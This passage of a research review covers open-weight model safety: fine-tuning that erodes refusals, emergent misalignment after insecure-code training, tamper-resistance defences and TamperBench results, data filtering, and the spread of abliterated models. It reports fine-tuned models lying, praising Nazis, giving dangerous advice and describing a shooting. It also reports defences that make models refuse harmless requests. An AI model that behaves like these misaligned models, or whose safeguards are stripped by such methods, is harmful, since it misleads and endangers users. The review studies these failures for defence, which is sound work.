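*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) did not test whether models could break into systems. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful requests as on harmless quiz questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score will be too high if dangerous questions are harder. It may also be too low for an attacker who gives the model tools and lets it try repeatedly. The paper lists two other limitations: the datasets were small, and the toolkit offered only two ways to remove safeguards.

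Carrying out an attack also requires persistence and planning, which a quiz does not test. Even on a cyber range, it can be hard to tell which skill is missing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that a model may stall because it lacks the cyber skill for one step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

All eleven models came out in 2024, and none had the extensive tool-use training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. So their scores are a poor guide to how dangerous current open-weight models are in absolute terms.

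Later researchers came closer to the direct measurement that Dombrowski and colleagues wanted. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) object that WMDP is mainly a multiple-choice proxy for dangerous knowledge. They built 430 tasks around real vulnerabilities and security puzzles. Where they could check results automatically, they generally ran a model's exploit against a vulnerable and a repaired copy of the target, and counted it as a success only if it worked on the first and failed on the second. Refusals and failed attempts both score zero, so the success rate reflects both willingness and skill on the same request, and there is no need to multiply separate scores.

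As released, the three open-weight models from 2026 in that study completed between 59 and 64 per cent of the risky requests that could be checked. None refused more than ten of its 1,290 assignments. Removing their refusals could therefore have added almost nothing on these tasks, and their safety gap would have been close to zero.

A narrow safety gap may mean that a model knows little, that its safeguards are hard to remove, or that it rarely refused in the first place. Anyone judging a release therefore also has to look at the model's score after its safeguards are removed. The wording of requests also matters. Saebo and colleagues set security tasks, while Dombrowski and colleagues asked openly malicious questions, which the same 2026 models might refuse more often.

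The closed models in *CyberDualEval* refused far more, but Saebo and colleagues found that 99.5 per cent of those refusals came from filters run by the provider or from automatic switches to another model. The filters often stopped a request before the model could refuse, so the figure does not show how the models would have behaved without the filters. The closed models' low success rates on risky requests are therefore no evidence that safety training in the weights would hold after a download.

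## CyberLLMInstruct and insecure code: safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model want something like a coding assistant that knows their software or a tool that can analyse malware. They can weaken the model's refusals without intending to. Dombrowski and colleagues weakened a small Llama model's refusals by retraining it on nothing but safe replies. An early study by Qi and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), found that harmless data do less damage than harmful data. Research from 2025 onwards shows what can happen when the training data concern computer security.

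### A security dataset and seven models

In *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), ElZemity, Arief and Li of the University of Kent describe a dataset they built for training security assistants. Its 54,928 instruction-response pairs draw on capture-the-flag challenges, academic papers, industry reports and databases of known vulnerabilities. The researchers call the data pseudo-malicious. They explain in a follow-up, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025), that the responses describe attacks step by step, partly in pseudo-code, but contain no working harmful code. Malware accounts for 35 per cent of the material, and phishing and other social engineering for 25 per cent.

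CyberLLMInstruct fine-tuned seven open-weight models on its dataset. The models' security skills improved, and the best one scored 92.5 per cent on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge. But every model became less safe against every type of attack tested. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, dropped from 0.95 to 0.15.

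The drop is less surprising given that the training data contain tens of thousands of examples of an assistant explaining attacks. Someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals might choose similar material, and the researchers' legitimate purpose does not change the effect of training on it.

### Rewording the training data

In the follow-up, ElZemity and colleagues repeated the experiment on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using different testing software. They also tried a remedy: they had a language model rewrite every pair in the dataset to warn about misuse, state legal limits and explain the defensive uses, while keeping the technical content. Many commercial models refused the task, so the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, partly because it had fewer safeguards.

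They then ran 14,395 adversarial tests on three versions of each model. The table gives the percentage of tests failed, from the best of the four models to the worst, in four of the seven categories.

| Type of test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the original data | Fine-tuned on the reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 7.8–9.5% | 63.2–72.0% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 15.4–19.0% | 55.6–63.0% | 11.0–13.4% |
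| "Data and model poisoning", which includes requests for malware and toxic text | 11.8–14.0% | 69.5–75.0% | 11.0–12.8% |
| Misinformation | 14.9–17.6% | 72.9–77.5% | 19.0–22.4% |

In six of the seven categories, all four models failed less often after training on the reworded data than before any fine-tuning. In the seventh, misinformation, all four did slightly worse than before. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the results are averages of five runs and the pattern is the same in every model. But the models were small, and the study gives no separate failure rate for malware requests.

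ElZemity and colleagues claim that the models trained on the reworded data kept their technical usefulness, but the follow-up reports no test of the models' security skills. A model can also have a low failure rate without refusing requests. Because the reworded data kept the technical content, a model may have learned to describe an attack and add a warning, which would do little to hinder an attacker.

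### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Insecure code contains flaws that an attacker could exploit, whereas offensive code exploits such flaws. Programmers often write insecure code by accident, and a model that produces it endangers whoever runs the code.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Python tasks paired with answers that contained security flaws. In these examples, the user had not asked for flaws and the assistant did not warn of them. The fine-tuned models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The 2025 team called this emergent misalignment because nothing of the kind appeared in the training data.

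Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models misbehave broadly in the original tests, so the flawed code alone could not explain the effect. The researchers suggested that supplying insecure code unannounced implies a bad intent that is absent when a teacher asks for flawed examples.

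In the study's best-known result, the fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. That figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower rate better reflects how such a model behaves in general. The effect can be stronger in other models, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites a rate of about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1.

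These experiments show that training a model on a narrow programming task can change its behaviour on subjects that whoever trains it would have no reason to check. They provide little direct evidence about offensive code, because no question involved writing exploits and the results do not show that the models became better at hacking or more willing to help with it.

### How common the effect is

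Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They replaced the eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences, and another model scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. Because almost any fine-tuning can weaken safety a little, they measured the effect against a control:

emergent misalignment = average score after secure-code training − average score after insecure-code training

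DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed a sentence about betrayal by a trusted person with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, the model described tracking the person down and shooting them.

GPT-4o again became misaligned, with a difference of 2.38 points. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run, and the rest, including OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, did so in neither. The effect tended to grow with model size (a correlation of 0.67) but was consistent only in models above 200 billion parameters. Few models of that size were tested, so the threshold is tentative. Betley and colleagues had also reported a marked effect in a Qwen coding model with only 32 billion parameters, using different questions.

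Training on flawed code therefore does not always cause misalignment. But a small model that avoids misalignment can still lose its safeguards in other ways, as the small models trained on CyberLLMInstruct did.

### What goes wrong inside the model

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as erosion, in which fine-tuning wears away the model's alignment and lets older tendencies return. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued instead that fine-tuning amplifies something already in the model. They compared the internal activity of models before and after training and found patterns that correspond to badly behaved characters. One of these, a "toxic persona", had the most influence on whether a model became misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing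 a misalignment persona* notes that researchers cannot distinguish erosion from amplification by looking at a model's answers, so they have to examine its internals.

Each explanation has some evidence. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more, which fits erosion. But Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in models that had never had safety training, which erosion cannot explain.

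Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning four open-weight models strengthened patterns linked to deception and manipulation, and weakened others linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. By adjusting single patterns, the researchers made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

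A model that has read many stories about villains already associates one kind of harmful behaviour with others, so training it to do secret harm in one field may bring out the rest. This may explain why fine-tuning on insecure code changes behaviour far beyond code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports a related argument, that general misalignment is a more stable solution for training to settle on than misbehaviour confined to one task.

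### Remedies, and what they can hide

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the learning. OpenAI's service does not give customers these intermediate copies, so for GPT-4o they adjusted the weights more gently during training, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of task performance. Because the task was to write insecure code, the repaired models behaved better in conversation but still wrote flawed programs.

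Early stopping also worked less well on other data. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90 per cent of the learning. They suggest that medical advice is closer in meaning than code to the harms they tested for. They also cite earlier work in which training on security or medical data caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. A company that trains a model on security advice should probably not count on early stopping.

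Other researchers change the training itself. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* cites a method that suppresses selected internal patterns during training. This method reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in one Qwen model. An easier approach is to train the model on harmless examples after the insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred such examples restored a misaligned model's behaviour.

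Dubiński and colleagues show that such repairs may be less complete than they look. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. When the researchers formatted the same questions to resemble a coding task, a model trained on a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time.

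Training on harmless conversation after the insecure code worked much better. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41 per cent of the coding-style questions, although that was still several times its rate on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the control dataset in which users ask for insecure code to use in teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on that data looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect, and models trained on secure code did not show it.

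### Why the original safety test does not carry over

A safety test measures the behaviour of one set of weights, and fine-tuning produces a different set. The original developer cannot know what data later users will train on. If misbehaviour appears mainly in contexts that resemble that data, as it did in several of these experiments, a standard set of questions is likely to miss it.

The CyberLLMInstruct results also support Microsoft and NVIDIA's warning about ordinary quality checks, since the models got better at security questions while their safety scores fell sharply. Safety can also improve, as it mostly did with the reworded data, so the original model's result doesn't show whether fine-tuning will make it more or less safe. For these reasons, *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that safety training and red-teaming give less assurance for any model that users can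 train further, including closed models with a fine-tuning service.

### What a provider of hosted fine-tuning can do

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads training examples and the provider trains a separate version of its closed model on them. The customer uses that version through the provider's interface and never receives the weights. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 this way. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes such services as a standard way for major providers to let customers adapt models.

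The provider can screen the data before training and reject harmful examples. But *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) reports that customers can alter ordinary-looking data so that it weakens a model's safeguards without setting off a filter.

The provider can mix safety examples into the training data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several defences and found that this worked best overall, provided that aligned and misaligned models differed sharply on the examples. Models trained this way could still learn harmless tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein want providers to let customers inspect intermediate copies of the model and monitor alignment during training.

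The provider can also test the finished model before the customer uses it. Work by Dubiński and colleagues suggests that the test prompts need to resemble the customer's data, and the provider can write such prompts because it holds that data. If a problem appears only later, the provider can filter the model's replies, retrain the model or withdraw access.

With an open-weight model, these steps fall to whoever does the fine-tuning, who can also stop training early.

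## TamperBench: whether safeguards can be made to survive modification

Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot supervise later fine-tuning, so any lasting protection has to be part of the weights. Researchers have tried training models to withstand tampering, removing dangerous knowledge after training, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The first two approaches mostly failed when other researchers tested them. Filtering the training data has done better, but the main evidence comes from biology, and in computer security dangerous knowledge is much harder to separate from useful knowledge.

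### Training against simulated tampering

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but does not prepare it for further training by someone else. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defence from 2025, is designed to address this. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack and checks whether the attacked version is more likely to give a harmful answer than a refusal. It then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version keeps refusing. This is meant to make the model hard for real attackers to retrain.

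SEAM, another defence from 2025, is meant to make a model worse at everything else if an attacker trains it to answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning moves the weights in whichever direction reduces the model's errors on the training examples. SEAM is designed to arrange the weights so that the direction for harmful examples is opposite to the direction for harmless ones.

Both methods also have to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, so they minimise a combined quantity:

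total loss = defence loss + λ × usefulness loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and λ sets how much weight ordinary ability gets relative to the defence. In practice the two aims conflict. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied each defence to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The ordinary model scored 68.0 per cent, the SEAM version 63.0 and the TAR version 47.4. Both defended versions also refused more than 2 per cent of harmless instructions, compared with 0.1 per cent for the ordinary model.

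### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove a trained model's knowledge of a subject. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards a random pattern while trying to keep its activity on other text the same.

Removing dangerous knowledge is difficult because it overlaps with harmless knowledge. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, applied RMU to five models. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP fell from 79.2 to 22.9 per cent, about the same as guessing. Its average on harmless exam questions, which covered biology, virology and non-scientific subjects, fell only from 79.7 to 72.7 per cent. That average fell further in other models, from 71.9 to 51.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 73.2 to 52.0 per cent in Microsoft's Phi-4.

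Refusal training can be just as indiscriminate. When Lee and colleagues trained the Qwen model to refuse dangerous biology questions, it also refused many harmless ones, and its average fell to 47.9 per cent.

A model that has unlearned a subject may still reveal useful information about it. The RMU version of Qwen almost never refused dangerous questions asked without a list of possible answers, and it got 91.2 per cent of them wrong. But at least one of three AI judges found actionable detail in 13.8 per cent of its replies, compared with 45.0 per cent for the original model.

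Unlearning also tends not to last. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning within minutes.

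### How TamperBench compares defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, so published claims are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

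*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. Sixteen were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. Two kinds of tampering imitated a developer fine-tuning on harmless data, and six were deliberately malicious fine-tuning. The last interfered with the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights. The researchers tried 40 variations of each attack on each model, because a defence that stops one version may fail against a slightly different one.

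They measured lost safety with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. They measured retained usefulness with MMLU-Pro, another broad exam. For each attack, they reported

the highest StrongREJECT score among variations that kept MMLU-Pro at 90 per cent or more of its original value

For example, if a model scored 50 per cent on the exam before tampering, any variation that left it below 45 per cent did not count. Without this limit, the test would exaggerate the danger. The most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B dropped from 59 to 18 per cent on the exam, and a model that damaged would probably not help an attacker much.

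Although MMLU-Pro is only one exam, it is a reasonable rough guide to a model's usefulness here. When tampering cut the MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, scores for programming, mathematics, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least as much in 79 to 89 per cent of cases.

### What TamperBench found

All 21 models had at least one serious weakness. After the most effective attack, each scored above 0.74 for harmfulness while keeping at least 90% of its exam score. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 for harmfulness.

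Some models resisted tampering slightly better than others. Qwen3-4B, which had been through Alibaba's full training, averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the version without the later stages. In the Llama 3 family, the versions with later training resisted less well, so that training doesn't reliably make a model harder to tamper with. Even for Qwen3-4B, the gap narrowed under the most effective attack, where the two versions scored 0.85 and 0.89.

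Only two of the five defended models showed any improvement. One used TAR, and the other used contrastive representation learning (CRL), which extends circuit breaking.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | MMLU-Pro before tampering | Worst harmfulness score after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | about 45% | 0.88 |
| With CRL | about 45% | 0.87 |
| With TAR | about 18% | about 0.76 |

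TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score the most, but it also cut the model's exam score by more than half before any attack. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL barely lowered the exam score but gave almost no protection against malicious attacks. It helped a little against accidental damage to the safeguards. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model's harmfulness score averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

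Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves, each to three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46 per cent to under 10 per cent, but the models' average harmfulness after malicious attacks was at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried a milder attack, with less training and very little harmful data. With tuned settings, one defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, none of the tuned defences brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82. Defences like this might therefore suit a company that offers hosted fine-tuning, since it can limit how customers train its model, whereas someone with a copy of the weights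 can train it without those limits.

Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters. In a few preliminary tests on larger ones, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under a type of attack that took the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83. This gives no reason to expect size alone to protect a model. The scores cover harmful requests in general, so they do not measure how well a tampered model could write an exploit. TamperBench can test models that lack dangerous knowledge, but the published results cover only defences meant to preserve refusals.

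In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues reported that published defences against harmful fine-tuning were also weak against simpler methods. They proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which follows the same logic as TAR. During training, ART simulates abliteration and adjusts the weights so that the abliterated version becomes worse at producing harmful answers.

ART reduced the success rate of abliteration on Llama 3.1 8B from 99 to 65 per cent, but harmful fine-tuning succeeded about 77 per cent of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR lowered the rates to 67 per cent for abliteration and 43 per cent for fine-tuning, the best overall result in the study. In a small Gemma model, ART raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11 per cent. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require removing the harmful knowledge, because a model that still has it can be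 made to reveal it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They built on earlier evidence that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin layer on top of what a model already knows, and that further training can easily remove that layer. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would have to learn it from scratch.

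The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the team listed terms from papers on dangerous biology and flagged every document containing at least two of them. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the milder filter used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed 4.96 per cent of all documents in that stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

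The researchers tested for dangerous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

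To test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, the team trained the models on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after training, by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the knowledge either.

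This is the strongest evidence that a safeguard in the weights can survive deliberate modification, but O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection it offers. Each attack ran for only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. An attacker could run one for longer, and a better attack might have succeeded. They think good training data may be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also weaker than other open models of similar size and had not been trained as chatbots.

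The most important limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it receives while running. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little in such cases.

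Another experiment trained models on false information about dangerous biology to try to make real knowledge harder to acquire. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about dangerous biology.

### Newer forms of filtering

Later researchers have tried to make filtering more precise or harder to undo. One approach removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of a useful document. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in the larger ones. This is encouraging, but the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger.

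Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training data, then returned to some of them at regular intervals during training and adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting them. To measure resistance, they counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

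| Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| RMU applied after filtering | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2 million tokens is still very little, less than 1 per cent of the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because predicting the text of medical papers is a different test from answering questions about dangerous biology. Even so, the low numbers are a reason not to treat 300 million tokens as a general measure of how much retraining filtering can withstand.

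Suppression only slightly reduced the model's general ability, but it made the model worse at biology, which was, of the subjects it was supposed to retain, the one closest to medicine. If suppression had a similar side effect in cybersecurity, it would make models worse at programming, one of the main reasons people use them.

### Could filtering work for cyber?

The UK AI Security Institute lists offensive cyber among the subjects developers could filter. Whether this would work depends partly on how much of hacking is precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking includes some precise knowledge, such as the details of a known vulnerability or how a particular piece of malware works, but much of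 the rest is general programming skill, which a model learns from ordinary code. A lack of security facts, for instance, was not the main limit on gpt-oss in OpenAI's tests.

Filtering also requires a line between what to remove and what to keep, and biology offers some fairly clear ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes how the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Harmful and useful security writing are rarely so easy to separate. A notice that explains how to fix a flaw usually also reveals where the flaw is, and a course on writing secure code has to show insecure code.

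Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering training data gives more durable protection when it removes an entire field of science or engineering than when it removes a narrow topic. But removing all of computer security would make a model much less useful to defenders and probably worse at ordinary programming. If the developer removed only openly malicious material, the model would keep those uses but could still derive many attacks from what remained. Moonshot's unverified figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are consistent with this, showing only a modest drop in its hacking score after filtering.

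An attacker would probably also find it easier to restore a model's missing knowledge in security than in biology. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a shortage of good training data would slow anyone trying to restore dangerous biological knowledge. In security, much of the material is already public, as the sources behind CyberLLMInstruct show. It is also much easier to check whether a program works than whether a biological procedure does, so an attacker can more easily tell good training examples from bad ones.

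A filtered model may also be able to look up information missing from its training data. No model knows about vulnerabilities discovered after its training, so anyone using one to study a new flaw already has to supply the details. A filtered model with good programming skills could read those details too, and the harness could let it test its ideas and try again. The biology experiment shows only that a filtered model can find an answer in a short passage, which is much easier than turning a description of a flaw into a working exploit. A model without background in security might search badly or fail to recognise what matters, as a human novice would. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

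Filtering the training data might still be worthwhile against simpler offensive code. Removing ready-made malware and phishing material might make a model less useful to people who cannot program well. Filtering seems much less likely to stop a skilled attacker who uses a strong coding model to analyse software.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about dual-use knowledge in general. It acknowledges that filtering such knowledge is hard to get right, but considers it safer than relying on safeguards added after training, because those are currently weak. It also suggests that a developer could train the filtered material back into a model at reasonable cost. A company could then, in principle, publish the filtered weights and offer the retrained model to vetted security teams through its own service.

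Lee and colleagues leave dangerous knowledge in the model and instead control when the model uses it. They mark dangerous sentences in the training data with a special token and train the model to answer dangerous questions only when that token is present. Models with more knowledge of the dangerous subject refused more selectively, and the method also outperformed the alternatives in a cybersecurity test. But it depends on the provider keeping the weights and deciding when the token appears, so it offers no protection once the weights have been downloaded.

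### What the 2026 review lists as unsolved

A March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* lists 16 open technical problems. Those on training data include the question of cyber and how to filter multilingual text, images and other media without losing too much harmless material. Nobody can yet predict whether a model will develop a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless. A larger model that learns more from each example might need stricter filtering.

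According to the review, each existing method of tamper-resistant training prepares a model for only a narrow range of attacks. The review suggests training against a wider variety and starting during the main stage of training, which Glarou and Jaggi later tried with suppression. It adds that methods applied after training may be fundamentally limited and may never remove some kinds of knowledge completely. For models that can look things up, the review found no safeguard that survives tampering.

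Most studies of tamper resistance focus on fine-tuning rather than other changes, such as merging models, compressing them or removing parts of them. Nobody has worked out which attacks a good test must include, and trying them all would take too many resources. There is also no practical way to check the thousands of modified models already online.

The remaining problems are about releasing models and tracing them afterwards. A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers for a trial period, but nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to reconstruct that part. Watermarks in the weights could help identify where a modified model came from, although common changes such as fine-tuning and compression can make them undetectable.

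Casper and colleagues also examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of modifying the weights. Developers may have taken safety measures that they didn't document.

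The review leaves open whether tamper resistance can ever be a serious obstacle. An attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to retrain even a model that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

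## Altered copies of Llama and Gemma: how models without refusals spread

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered, so they do not have to overcome the safeguards themselves. Public sites offer thousands of these altered copies, many based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

### The Financial Times and Alice tests

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on tests of altered models that it ran with Alice, an AI security company. The newspaper used a publicly available tool to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the article. The altered model answered questions on dangerous subjects that the original had refused to discuss.

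In the article's one specific example of malicious code, an altered version of Gemma 3 wrote a program to steal credit card information. The article does not report whether the program worked, so the example is better evidence that the model complies with malicious requests than that it can write working malware.

Alice had published a broader test in April, described in Orr (2026), *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*. The company altered six models with the same tool and gave the original and altered versions 110 dangerous requests each, including some for malware and phishing. The originals consistently refused, while the altered versions complied with 96 to 100 per cent of requests. One model went from refusing every request to refusing none, and Orr suggests that stronger safety training gives no extra resistance to abliteration.

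Six models are too few to settle that, and Alice sells products that detect dangerous AI activity. Other researchers have found less complete effects. Hadetskyi and colleagues measured a limited drop in cybercrime refusals, and a 2025 study by Sokhansanj found that uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. A copy labelled "uncensored" may therefore still refuse many unsafe requests.

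The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these models had been downloaded 13 million times. The article includes no independent check of either figure. He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

### Counting altered models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, has the most detailed count of altered models. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and had a language model sort the results. The company found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Compression makes a model small enough to run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, and the search did not cover private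 collections or other hosting sites.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead mapped which models and datasets derived from which others, and inferred from this which models lacked safeguards. They tested a random sample of 84 models from their results, and all 84 were uncensored. The available counts differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Number |
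|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, published August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including compressed copies and some models that never had any | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs, to early March 2026 | Originals with refusals deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, to early March 2026 | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| The tool's author, May 2026 | Models made with his tool, by his own account | More than 3,500 |
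| WXXI News, May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | More than 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker, for July 2026 | Models on Hugging Face tagged as altered | More than 6,500 |

The number of abliterated models has grown quickly. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), reprinted from the US broadcaster NPR, puts the 2024 figure at about 600, a tenth of the May 2026 figure. 10a Labs attributes much of the recent growth to the tool that the Financial Times used. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before the tool's release and an average of about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

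At that rate, roughly 1,500 new originals would have appeared by early March, and the tool accounted for just over half of those published in 2026. The author's figure of 3,500, from about two months later, is well above what 10a Labs' count of originals would suggest. He may have counted compressed copies as well, or production may have risen again.

Llama and Gemma are the most common starting points for altered Western models, with Llama accounting for 52 per cent and Gemma for 17 per cent of those whose original 10a Labs could identify. Chinese models' share of new altered models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed close to half. Most of these Chinese models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs thinks modifiers choose Qwen because it is widely used.

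### What Hugging Face removed and what it left

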